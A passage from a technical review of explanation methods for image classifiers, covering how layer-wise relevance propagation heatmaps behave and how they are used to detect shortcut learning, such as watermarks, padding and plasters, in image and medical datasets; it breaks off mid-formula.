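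A second study changed the lightness of whole pictures, using 30,000 photographs of animals or vehicles coded as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, half the animals were darker than normal and half the vehicles were lighter. Networks trained on it had an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 on balanced photographs. Darkness was as informative as brightness in the confounded version, but both LRP rules gave the lightness channel more relevance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, however the networks were trained. The gap was somewhat wider after confounded training, especially with LRP-αβ. Deconvolution, an older method that does not multiply by the input, was the only method whose results did not follow the brightness.

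### Why a value of zero gets no relevance

The behaviour of LRP-ε follows from its arithmetic. Take the basic rule, LRP-0, and move the activation $a_i$ outside the sum:

$$R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} \frac{R_j}{z_j} .$$

For an active ReLU neuron, the activation equals the total $z_j$, so $R_j / z_j$ is its relevance per unit of activation. Call this $g_j$. Dividing both sides by $a_i$ gives

$$g_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, g_j ,$$

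where the sum covers the active neurons. This is the chain rule for computing a gradient. At the output $g = 1$, because the relevance there is the score itself, so at the pixels

$$R_i = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} .$$

LRP-0 thus multiplies each input by the gradient. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) derived this result for networks with ReLU neurons, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) contains a proof for LRP-ε when ε is negligibly small. If the network has no bias terms, doubling every input doubles the output, and *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) uses this property to show that the products also add up to the score.

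An input of zero therefore gets zero relevance, however strongly the network responds to it. The small network with an object and a watermark as inputs makes this concrete. For a picture with both, the gradient is 0 for the object and 4 for the watermark. Both inputs are 1, so LRP-0 gives the watermark all 4 units of relevance. Now code the watermark the other way round, with $u = 0$ when it is present and $u = 1$ when it is absent. To compute the same function, the network needs bias terms:

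$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - u + 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 3u + 3) .$$

The picture with both the object and the watermark still scores 4, and removing the watermark still lowers the score to 1. But the watermark's relevance is now $0 \times (-4) = 0$. The object's relevance is also 0, so all the relevance goes to the bias terms. In the picture without the watermark, the input $u = 1$ gets a relevance of −1. In absolute terms, the watermark's area now gets more relevance when the watermark is missing, as it did under LRP-ε with inverted colours.

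In an example from *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), heatmaps of gradient times input for a handwritten 3 clearly show the 3, whichever digit's score is being explained. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) showed that changing the inputs' zero point can also alter a heatmap without changing the model's behaviour. It did this by adding a constant to the inputs and compensating for it inside the network.

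There is a partial remedy. LRP's developers have a separate propagation rule for the pixel layer, called $z^{\mathcal{B}}$, which takes the range of possible pixel values into account. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, used it on a VGG-16 network. For values between 0 and 1, it replaces the contribution $x_i w_{ij}$ with

$$x_i w_{ij} - w_{ij}^- ,$$

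where $w_{ij}^-$ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. Inverting the code turns $x_i$ into $1 - x_i$ and reverses the sign of the weight, and these two changes leave the expression the same. In the small network, the rule assigns 1 to the object and 3 to the watermark under both codes. Clark and colleagues used default settings and did not report a test of this rule. It would remove the dependence on the colour code, though not necessarily the preference for sharp edges.

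### Relevance for a suppressor

A suppressor, such as the blank wall that shows only the brightness of the room, also gets relevance. It can even get more than the informative input. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurement channels. The first averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other. The second averages zero in both, so it carries no information about the class. But the noise in the two channels is correlated, and when it raises the second by some amount, it tends to lower the first by twice as much. The best linear score is therefore

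$$f = x_1 + 2x_2 .$$

The uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. Its own correlation with the label is almost zero (0.04), but using it raises the score's correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92. Suppose noise lowers the informative channel from 1.5 to 0.7 and raises the uninformative one to 0.4. The score is 0.7 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.5, so the noise cancels out. LRP-0 assigns 0.7 to the informative channel and 0.8 to the uninformative one, so more than half of the evidence seems to come from a channel that cannot distinguish the classes.

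Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the general case. If $c$ is the correlation of the noise and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are its standard deviations in the two channels, the weights of the best classifier satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2} ,$$

so the suppressor has zero weight only if the noise is uncorrelated. Most of the methods they analysed gave it importance. A few gave it none, and all of these use statistics of the training data as well as the model. One example multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. A version of deep Taylor decomposition, the framework behind several LRP rules, also succeeds if its reference point is an estimate of the noise. With the usual rules, LRP failed to reject suppressors in the simulations of *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth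 data with suppressor variables* (2021), which Klaus-Robert Müller, one of LRP's developers, co-wrote.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the heatmap is used for. Wilming and colleagues tentatively define a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, and by that definition the second channel's relevance is wrong. But the model does use the channel, and changing it changes the score, so the heatmap is reasonable evidence of what the model responds to, though poor evidence of whether it has a shortcut. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* that the field must settle such definitions before anyone can use explanations for quality control.

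A translucent watermark could also be a suppressor, since subtracting it where it covers a cat's ear would help a network recognize the cat. But suppression cannot be the main cause of the results above. If it were, the watermark would have had much more relevance in the balanced networks, which had learned to deal with it, than in those that had never seen it, but it had less.

### The dispute over randomised weights

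The suspicion that heatmaps depend too little on the model predates the watermark experiment. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing it by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, for example layer by layer from the output downwards. Because the weights contain everything the network has learned, a heatmap that stays the same without them cannot help find errors in what was learned.

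Sixt, Granz and Landgraf applied this test to LRP and related methods on 200 ImageNet photographs in *When Explanations Lie* (2019). Most versions of LRP-αβ did badly, including the common choices α = 1, β = 0 and α = 2, β = 1. In another comparison, which needs no random weights, they used LRP-αβ with β = 0 to compute heatmaps of one photograph for two answers, "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The two heatmaps were almost identical.

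Their explanation relies on the fact that this rule never passes down negative shares. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the one directly below and 40 per cent to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left neuron, the split is 60 to 40 after one layer and 50.02 to 49.98 after five. Starting on the right gives almost the same result after five layers, so the heatmap retains almost no information about where the relevance began. Sixt and colleagues prove that products of such non-negative matrices converge this way under fairly general conditions. With α = 2 and β = 1, some shares are negative and the proof does not apply, but they observed the convergence there too.

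LRP-0 avoids the problem because gradients do not converge like this. A common mixture, with LRP-0 in the top layers and LRP-αβ below, helped only partly. On VGG-16, the top layers could strengthen or weaken whole areas of the heatmap but not change the detail within them. So LRP-0 keeps the information from the top layers but scales it by pixel value, while LRP-αβ depends less on pixel value but loses much of that information.

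Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's developers, replied that the randomisation test is a bad way to rank methods. They found that LRP did poorly on it but beat several gradient methods in a test that covered parts of the picture and measured how the output changed. One reason they give for the discrepancy is that the usual measure of similarity between heatmaps depends on their covariance, which is zero for two maps of unrelated noise, so a method can pass by being noisy. The other is that randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. In networks with connections that skip layers, even the outputs may change little. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of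 a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories remained clearly correlated with the original ones.

They also cite work showing that Integrated Gradients passes the test if the sign of the attributions is kept, and other studies, including *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), showing that results vary with the model and the task. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) later offers a theory of why many such heatmaps hardly change. It interprets them as the input information that the network used, not as a score for each input.

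Binder and colleagues make a good case against using the randomisation test to rank methods. However, their two arguments do not explain why the heatmaps for a cat and a spaniel coincide, because nobody had randomised that network. Wilming and colleagues also showed that a simple form of the covering test, which Binder and colleagues use as their own measure, gives better scores to heatmaps that mark suppressors as important.

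The argument about noise applies poorly to the watermark experiment, because a heatmap of pure noise would give a value near 1, not near 2. The argument about the lower layers applies better, because any network that recognises animals is likely to have edge detectors there, and lettering will activate them whether or not the upper layers use it.

### How far the result reaches

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply to Clark and colleagues, but their conclusion warrants caution for several reasons.

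Taking absolute values discards the sign of the relevance, which is much of what LRP is meant to provide. If half of the watermark's pixels have a relevance of 1 and the other half −1, they contribute nothing in total, but the measure counts them as strongly relevant. If a network uses the watermark as a shortcut for "dog", the watermark's relevance should have a clearly positive sum when it is present. In the balanced networks the sum might be close to zero, and signed heatmaps would then distinguish the two kinds of network. In the example of Haufe and colleagues, the suppressor's relevance likewise averages zero within each class, while the informative channel's averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other. Clark and colleagues used absolute values to measure importance regardless of class, which matches how people often look at heatmaps. They did not test whether the sum of signed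 relevance would have separated the networks.

The watermark was also only a partial shortcut. A classifier using only the watermark would reach an AUROC of 0.80, while the networks trained without watermarks reached 0.90 from the animals alone. The confounded networks reached 0.92 by combining the two, so the animal probably remained their main evidence. If every dog image and no cat image had carried the watermark, the difference between confounded and balanced networks might have been larger.

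Clark and colleagues also omit how the watermark changed each photograph's score, reporting only how it changed the heatmap, although they had the paired photographs needed for this intervention test. If the balanced networks' scores changed when the watermark was added, some of the relevance assigned to it reflected a real effect. The AUROC figures make a large effect unlikely, but they would not reveal a change that was the same for cats and dogs.

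The experiment covers one small type of network for each study, and it matches the original horse case less closely than the paper suggests. Lapuschkin and colleagues obtained the 2019 watermark heatmap from the Fisher vector classifier using LRP-ε and the flat rule, not the LRP-αβ settings that the paper describes as its source. The argument about pixel values does not directly apply to that classifier, because it first converts patches into descriptions of their edges.

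In the 2019 comparison, the neural network's heatmap did not highlight the watermark. This does not necessarily refute the salience explanation, because the lettering may have been faint or partly missing in the smaller, cropped picture that the network received. The test with edited horse photographs is better evidence that only the Fisher vector classifier used the watermark, because it does not depend on a heatmap.

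Findings that rest on heatmaps alone, such as the VGG-16 result of Bykov and colleagues, are more open to doubt. Researchers have continued to infer shortcuts from heatmaps since the experiment appeared. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses photographs of faces with a watermark whose transparency is correlated with whether the person is smiling, and treats relevance on the watermark as clear evidence that the model exploits it. The model quite likely does exploit the watermark, because the shortcut was built into the data. But testing whether the heatmap is evidence of this would require training a second model on the same faces with the transparency assigned at random.

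## Searching whole image collections for shortcuts

Reading heatmaps one by one is impractical for a large collection. ImageNet has more than a million photographs, and at ten seconds per heatmap, one person would need about 2,800 hours to get through a million. Researchers have therefore used computers to sort the heatmaps first, so that people need to inspect only a few suspicious groups. One such search found a shortcut in the same neural network that had ignored the watermark on the horse photographs.

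### Grouping similar heatmaps

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, assumes that a model using one shortcut on many photographs will produce similar heatmaps for them. It takes the classes one at a time:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every photograph of the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size, such as 20 by 20 cells, by adding up the relevance in each cell.
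3. Link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most.
4. Turn the links into a matrix called the graph Laplacian and compute its eigenvalues.
5. Read the number of groups from the eigenvalues and look at examples from each group.

For the fourth step, let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 if they are not. The matrix $W$ holds these values, the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each heatmap's number of links, and the Laplacian is $L = D - W$. If $v$ assigns a number to every heatmap, then

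$$(Lv)_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j),$$

so $L$ compares each heatmap's number with those of its neighbours. Suppose the heatmaps form two groups with no links between them. Assign 1 to every heatmap in the first group and 0 to the rest. Linked heatmaps then always have the same number, every difference is zero, and $Lv = 0$. This makes zero an eigenvalue, and it occurs once for each separate group. A few stray links between the groups create a few differences, which raise one of the zeros slightly.

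Six heatmaps are enough to show this. They form two groups of three, and each heatmap is linked to the other two in its group.

| Links between the groups | Eigenvalues | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | After the second |
| One | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 | After the second |
| Six | 0, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6 | After the first |

The number of small eigenvalues before the gap is the number of groups. One stray link between the two groups still leaves them distinct, but with six links they count as one. Real heatmaps rarely separate cleanly, so one looks for values near zero followed by a jump. Lapuschkin and colleagues link each of $n$ heatmaps to its $\log n$ nearest neighbours and rescale the Laplacian so that classes of different sizes can be ranked together.

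Separate groups of heatmaps mean that the model uses different strategies, which may all be valid, so a person still has to decide which groups look suspicious. In a recording of a network playing the video game Breakout, for example, the groups matched early and late phases of the game. SpRAy also compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it works better for a watermark that always sits in the same corner than for an artifact that moves around the picture.

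### Horses and aeroplanes in PASCAL VOC

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy divided the heatmaps of the horse photographs into four groups. Relevance was on the horse and rider in one group and on hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two it was on the watermark, with one group for portrait photographs and one for landscape. SpRAy probably separated these two because the mark falls in different cells once the heatmaps have the same shape. The photographs themselves formed a single group, as did the neural network's heatmaps, so the division came from how the Fisher vector classifier made its decisions, not from obvious differences between the pictures.

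The watermark was already known, so this result is a check on SpRAy. It is a useful one because horses came first when Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the twenty classes by their second eigenvalue. Comparing the accuracy of the two classifiers would have drawn attention to other classes, since the Fisher vector classifier trailed the network by more than 30 points of average precision on birds and dogs but by only about one point on horses.

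The aeroplane result was new to Lapuschkin and colleagues, who had missed it when they looked through heatmaps of all twenty classes by eye. Their neural network accepts only square pictures, so they had filled the missing strips by repeating the outermost pixels of each photograph, a common practice called padding. In a landscape photograph of an aeroplane in flight, this creates smooth blue strips above and below the picture. The eigenvalues for the network's aeroplane heatmaps had unusually large gaps, and one group of them showed strong relevance on the top and bottom borders. Inspecting the original photographs would not have revealed the problem either, because the software added the strips when it prepared the pictures for the network.

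To confirm the finding, they changed the padding of every aeroplane photograph in the test set. They tried mirrored image content, random noise, a random plain colour and sky blue, and also cropped the photographs to squares. Each alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score. Random noise lowered it most, followed by a random plain colour, while sky blue lowered it much less. With noise at the borders, the relevance there disappeared and the middle of the heatmap stayed almost the same.

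The researchers also changed the padding of about 4,700 photographs without aeroplanes, and a suitable plain colour raised the "aeroplane" score. General confusion does not explain this rise. Noise alone would be weaker evidence, since it might disturb the network's judgement of any object. The effect of the padding was larger when the strips were above and below the picture than at the sides, which fits the position of the relevance in the heatmaps.

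This intervention test covers a whole test set, whereas the edits in the horse case covered at most three photographs. However, the paper shows effect sizes only in plots and does not report how many photographs changed from "not aeroplane" to "aeroplane". The network also relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect false alarms when a camera points at an empty sky. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

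SpRAy's eigenvalues can also fail to reveal a strategy. The Fisher vector classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by empty background in the upper part of the picture, especially the upper left. This was hard to see in the eigenvalues, but the researchers noticed it in a two-dimensional map that places similar heatmaps close together.

### A thousand ImageNet classes

Comparing eigenvalues by hand is manageable for twenty classes but not for ImageNet's thousand. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) automated the comparison with a separability score. For each class, the score measures how far apart the groups of heatmaps are relative to the spread within them, averaged over several ways of dividing the heatmaps. They applied it to a VGG-16 network with publicly available weights.

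The researchers tested the ranking by manually checking 103 classes for artifacts: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign that a class contained a suspicious artifact. In the other two sets, the ranking was about as good as chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained artifacts. The search is therefore useful for finding shortcuts, but a low score does not show that a class is free of them. The test also relied on the researchers' own judgement of what counts as an artifact.

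An experiment with handwritten digits was a firmer test because Anders and colleagues added the shortcut themselves. They coloured 20 per cent of the examples of one digit, trained a network, and repeated this for each of the ten digits. Coloured and uncoloured examples separated clearly in the heatmaps for 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. For the digit 8, SpRAy missed a shortcut that the network used: the separability score was close to zero, even though the network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8.

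The paper reports watermarks, borders, repeated pictures and objects that often appear together in ImageNet. Its main text names the affected classes but does not count the affected photographs. The researchers pasted each of six artifacts into every test photograph from 100 classes and measured how the accuracy of an uncorrected network changed.

| Class | Artifact | Effect on accuracy of pasting it in |
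|---|---|---|
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre | Clear fall |
| Carton | Small Alibaba watermark, bottom right | Little change |
| Jigsaw puzzle | Pattern of the cut pieces | Collapse |
| Stole | Mannequin heads | Little change |
| Stole | Rounded picture corners | Little change |
| Garbage truck | Watermark, bottom left | Little change |
| Laptop | The same laptop lid, drawn from the same angle | Not tested this way |
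| Mountain bike | Grey border and watermark | Not tested this way |
| Swimming trunks | Bare male upper bodies | Not tested this way |

Four of the six barely affected accuracy. The garbage truck watermark is the most surprising of these, because it had high relevance and its heatmaps formed a group far from the others. This could happen if LRP gave relevance to lettering whether or not the network depended on it, as in the experiment by Clark and colleagues. But accuracy is a crude measure here, because a watermark could raise the "garbage truck" score of every photograph without raising it enough for the network to classify a dog as a truck. Changes in the score itself would have been more informative.

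The evidence for the characters on cartons is better. Besides the fall in accuracy, Anders and colleagues show that relevance on the characters fell in the heatmap of one photograph when they continued training on photographs from all classes with the characters pasted into some of them. It rose when they continued training on the unchanged photographs. This is close to the comparison with a second model that most reports lack, although it covers only one photograph.

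Some entries in the table are not clearly shortcuts. The researchers acknowledge that the pattern of the pieces is often the only feature that defines the jigsaw puzzle class. Bare upper bodies also appear with the object outside the collection, just as water appears around boats outside PASCAL.

The swimming trunks example also shows that SpRAy leaves much for people to judge. The group of upper bodies ranked third of 32 in distinctiveness, behind two groups of ordinary pictures of trunks. The groups separated best when Anders and colleagues applied SpRAy to relevance at an intermediate layer instead of at the pixels. The laptop lids and the grey border, however, separated best at the pixels, where an artifact with a fixed position is easy to recognise.

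### Measuring reliance inside the network

Pasting works poorly for a mannequin head, which varies from picture to picture. For such cases, Anders and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations in one layer to separate photographs with the artifact from photographs of the same class without it. The classifier's weights define a direction called a concept activation vector. Adding this vector to the activations of other photographs imitates the artifact.

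Adding the direction for mannequin heads lowered the average output for the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 is the largest output, and raised the output for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. Pasting a head into the photographs had hardly changed the accuracy. The two results are compatible because adding the direction shows how the network responds to a strong internal signal, not how strong a signal a real mannequin head produces. The direction may also contain other features that tend to appear with mannequin heads.

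The same method also provided evidence of a shortcut in ISIC 2019, a collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions. Some photographs show colourful sticking plasters next to the lesion, but only in the class of ordinary moles, which are benign. A model that learns this could classify a melanoma as harmless because there is a plaster beside it. Researchers already knew about the plasters before this analysis.

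Anders and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network that reached 82 per cent accuracy on photographs held back from training. Adding the plaster direction at a late layer raised the average probability of "mole" from 0.51 to 0.94 and lowered that of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11. Adding it at the input layer lowered both probabilities, which suggests that the direction there did not represent plasters. These averages come from the collection's labelled training photographs, and no melanoma in the test had a plaster pasted next to it. An internal signal associated with plasters can mislead the network, but these figures do not measure how often a real plaster would change the diagnosis.

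Anders and colleagues also suppressed the plaster direction at the same layer. They compared heatmaps from before and after the suppression for three photographs with plasters. Relevance fell sharply on the plasters and rose on the moles.

### Confident predictions with relevance outside the object

If a collection records where each object is, a computer can look for suspicious heatmaps without grouping them. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) selects photographs in which the model is confident, the most important pixel lies outside the object's box, and the heatmap passes a test of faithfulness. The test starts from a blurred photograph and restores its pixels in order of importance. If the model's score recovers quickly, the heatmap has probably identified the pixels the model relies on.

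The search used Grad-CAM, which combines the feature maps of a late layer, weighted by their gradients, into a coarse heatmap. The search would also work with LRP, since it needs only a score for every pixel.

Li and colleagues found photographs in PASCAL VOC in which a ResNet-50 network relied on a horse or a motorbike to recognise a "person". In COCO, a larger collection of everyday scenes, the network relied on the court to recognise a tennis racket, the player's clothes to recognise a baseball glove, and the poles to recognise skis. Among the network's mistakes, they also found that it had detected a person in a photograph of a motorbike with nobody on it. This is a natural test of what happens when the rider is removed, although they give only examples and no counts.

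Looking for the single most important pixel can catch a small watermark that the outside-inside relevance ratio would miss. But neither method can find a shortcut inside the object's bounding box, and most image collections for classification have no bounding boxes. The researchers acknowledge that the test of faithfulness also has a weakness, because partly restored photographs look unlike anything in the training data. In one of their examples, restoring a few more pixels raised the score from almost 0 to almost 1.

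### Splitting a heatmap by internal feature

A heatmap shows which part of an image the model used, but not what it used there. If relevance falls on a bird's head, the model could be responding to the colour of a stripe, its shape or the eye next to it. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by following the relevance through one internal feature at a time. In a convolutional network, such a feature is usually a single filter.

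Concept relevance propagation runs LRP as usual down to a chosen layer. There it keeps the relevance of a selected set of neurons $\theta$, sets the rest to zero, and continues:

$$R_i(\theta) = \sum_{j \in \theta} \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j .$$

The result is a heatmap for those neurons alone. If every neuron belongs to exactly one set, the separate heatmaps add up to the ordinary one. In the small network with an object and a watermark as inputs, the object's relevance under LRP-0 is 0 because contributions of 1 from the first hidden neuron and −1 from the second cancel out. Separate heatmaps for the two neurons show both contributions.

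To find out what a filter represents, Achtibat and colleagues collect the photographs in which it received the most relevance. The older practice is to collect those that activate it most, but a filter can be active without contributing to the network's answer. In a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, the photographs chosen by activation suggested that one set of filters responded to white strokes, while those chosen by relevance suggested that the network mainly used these filters to detect written characters.

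They had found these filters through a photograph of a safe, in which the relevance formed a band across a watermark. They then searched for other classes in which one of the filters, number 361, received high relevance, and found similar watermarks in images of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. Many were thin white lettering that is hard to see. A bright logo might receive relevance because it stands out. That explanation is less obvious for such faint marks, although a network's edge detectors may respond to lines that people overlook.

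To test how much the watermark mattered, Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 filters most relevant to the photograph of the safe, one after another. The filters had helped, but the network could still recognise the safe without them. The filter that responded to the watermark also had legitimate uses, such as detecting a puma's whiskers or a spider's web, so deleting it could damage performance on other classes.

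A watermark shared by so many classes is a different kind of shortcut from the one on the horse photographs. The network cannot use it to distinguish a safe from a mop, for example. At best, the network can use it to narrow the answer to the classes whose photographs often carry the mark, which is useful when there are 1,000 to choose from.

### Age and gender from photographs of faces

Shortcuts are harder to identify in models that predict social attributes, because there may be no agreed list of features that a model is allowed to use. *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (2017) applied LRP to networks that estimate age and gender from Adience, a collection of everyday photographs of faces. According to *Age and Gender Prediction From Face Images Using Attentional Convolutional Network* (2020), the study compared four network designs, with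 and without earlier training on other pictures, and tested them on faces aligned with different software.

The 2017 study concludes that training networks on other pictures first reduces overfitting and leads to "a holistic perception of the input", meaning that the networks used more of the face and depended less on isolated details. Comparing heatmaps is a sensible way to choose between networks, but a network that uses the whole face could still be unfair, for example by relying on make-up or hairstyle.

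In the same collection, Anders and colleagues found that their network, which was 94 per cent accurate, used shirt collars as evidence for "male". Collars are common in the photographs labelled "male" and rare in those labelled "female". Adding the collar direction at a late layer raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94. However, this rise is not due to collars alone, because the direction also responded to uncovered ears, which an earlier LRP analysis had linked to the "male" class, and sometimes to long hair in women's photographs.

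The network predicts gender by relying on a stereotype about clothes. This differs from the social bias of a hiring model that prefers men, where gender is a hidden input to another decision. High accuracy gives little protection, because the errors fall on people who do not match the stereotype, such as women in shirts, and the test set contains few of them.

Concept relevance propagation helps show which facial features a network uses to estimate age. Achtibat and colleagues found that ordinary heatmaps for three people of different ages all highlighted the area around the eyes. When they separated the evidence by feature, they found large irises for a small child, more of the white of the eye and clearer eyebrows for a young adult, and wrinkles for a person over 60. All of these are reasonable signs of age. However, people named the features by looking at example pictures, and other viewers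 might have named them differently.

### How well the findings hold up

| | Padding, aeroplanes | Characters, cartons | Plasters, skin lesions | Watermark, safes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the heatmap fall on the feature? | Yes, in a group of heatmaps | Yes, in a group of heatmaps | Yes, in examples | Yes, and in several other classes |
| Does the feature predict the label? | Very probably; no count | Probably; no count | Yes, it occurs in one class only; no count | Only in part, since many classes share it |
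| Does an intervention change the output? | Yes, over the whole test set | Yes, over 100 classes | Yes, but only by changing activations | Somewhat, by switching off filters for one photograph |
| Does the heatmap differ for a model that does not use it? | Not tested | Yes, after further training, in one example | Yes, after suppressing the plaster direction, in three examples | Not tested |
| Does correcting the model help on new data? | Not tested | Tested only on edited photographs | Tested only on edited activations | Not tested |

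The fourth question also depends on whether people can see the difference. Achtibat and colleagues tested this with two image classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions for pictures with the border and had to decide whether the border had influenced each prediction, so guessing would be right half the time.

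With concept relevance propagation, participants recognised the border's influence in 89 per cent of the cases where it existed and wrongly reported it in 27 per cent of the cases where it did not. The figures were 75 and 47 per cent with Grad-CAM, and 54 and 50 per cent with Integrated Gradients, which is little better than guessing. Ordinary LRP heatmaps ranked between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients in overall accuracy. With every method, participants were better at spotting a real influence than at ruling out a false one.

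Participants' impressions were a poor guide to their performance. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77 per cent, and gave the most wrong answers. Participants rated the heatmaps from LRP and Integrated Gradients clearest and the explanations from concept relevance propagation least clear. All of them also knew in advance to suspect the border, a considerable advantage over someone searching a collection for an artifact that nobody has described.

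## Medical images and recordings

Medical datasets are usually small and often combine images from several hospitals or scanners, so a label can easily coincide with how an image was made. Specialists can judge whether a heatmap fits the disease, but they may not know how software had processed the image. In the cases below, researchers started with different amounts of knowledge about the biases. They built most of the biases into the tissue slide data themselves, and with brain scans they tested for a shortcut they already suspected. With chest X-rays and brain recordings, heatmaps highlighted the suspect feature.

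### Tissue slides with built-in biases

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) trained convolutional networks to detect tumour in small patches of slides from 149 cases of skin, breast and lung cancer. They computed heatmaps with LRP-ε in the top layer and LRP-αβ (α = 1, β = 0) in the layers below. They also trained networks on data with known flaws and compared the resulting heatmaps with those of networks trained without those flaws.

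One flaw was an artifact that the researchers planted in every cancer patch. They replaced a 5 by 5 pixel square in the top left corner with a single colour close to that of stained tissue. The square covers 25 of the patch's 40,000 pixels and is hardly visible in some patches. The network trained on these patches reached 100 per cent accuracy on test patches, where the square also marked cancer. Its relevance was concentrated on that corner, both in individual heatmaps and in the class average.

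Salience probably doesn't explain this result, because the square blends in with the tissue, unlike a bright watermark. But the test was easy in other ways. The researchers knew where to look, and the perfect accuracy was already a sign of a problem, since their ordinary networks had F1 scores between 0.87 and 0.95. (The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms.) Putting the square on only 60 per cent of the cancer patches would have made the test more realistic. The accuracy might then have looked normal, and the network would still have needed real signs of cancer to identify the other patches.

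Another flaw arose in an existing collection of 2,116 breast tissue patches, where each label described only the cell at the centre. Most of the relevance was near the centre for a network trained on these patches, but it was more evenly spread for a network trained on random crops of 120 by 120 pixels. Every crop contains the labelled cell, which can be up to 40 pixels from the middle in each direction.

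Relying on the centre of a patch helps a network predict these labels. It causes errors only on other images, where Hägele and colleagues found that the network sometimes missed cancer cells away from the centre. They report that training on random crops improved the AUROC by 5 per cent. However, they calculate this AUROC from the heatmaps, by checking whether cancer cells have more positive relevance than other cells. The improvement is therefore in where the heatmaps place relevance, and does not show that the network's diagnoses became more accurate.

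For the last flaw, the researchers left dead tissue (necrosis) out of the skin cancer training data, and the resulting network mistook large areas of necrosis for cancer. On five test images, about half of the necrotic regions had positive average relevance, while a network trained on all the tissue had fairly constant relevance there. This flaw is a gap in the data rather than a shortcut, since the network had never seen necrosis. The error is visible without LRP because the network's plain scores would mark the necrotic patches as cancer, but the heatmap locates it more precisely.

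Hägele and colleagues found a possible bias that they had not introduced deliberately, involving lymphocytes, a type of immune cell. The heatmaps separated cancer cells from other cells less well for skin cancer than for the other two cancers. The researchers traced this to two of the five test images, in which lymphocytes had moved into the tumour and received small positive relevance. Without those images, the AUROC was 0.94. If lymphocytes appear mainly around tumours in the training patches, the network may treat them as evidence of cancer. That would be dangerous in inflamed but healthy tissue, where lymphocytes also gather. The researchers suggested this possible shortcut but did not count how often lymphocytes occur without a tumour or test the network on inflamed, healthy tissue.

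There are two further reasons for caution about these heatmaps. First, the researchers' baselines were blank and random heatmaps, which have an AUROC of 0.5. They also evaluated Grad-CAM heatmaps, but not a simple image filter. Cell nuclei take up a dark stain, and the nuclei of cancer cells are often larger and darker, so a filter for dark spots might also score above 0.5. Second, when 80 per cent of the patches in each training step showed cancer, instead of 50 per cent, the F1 score hardly changed (0.93 against 0.92), but nearly all the relevance became positive. A heatmap with more evidence for cancer may therefore reflect how common cancer was in the training patches.

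### Brain scans and the edge left by removing the skull

Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can show this. Before analysing a scan, researchers often use software to remove the skull and other tissue around the brain, a step called skull stripping. This sets everything outside the brain to zero, leaving a sharp artificial edge that networks might rely on.

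Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, studied scans of 128 patients and 290 healthy people from Graz, Austria. They trained a small three-dimensional convolutional network on whole-head scans and on skull-stripped ones, and made heatmaps using the equivalent of LRP-αβ (α = 1, β = 0). In both cases the relevance mostly reflected the brain's overall size and shape, and with whole-head scans some of it fell outside the brain.

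They also tried to correct this during training. Their relevance-guided network received whole-head scans, but its training minimised

$$L = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \sum_v M_v R_v .$$

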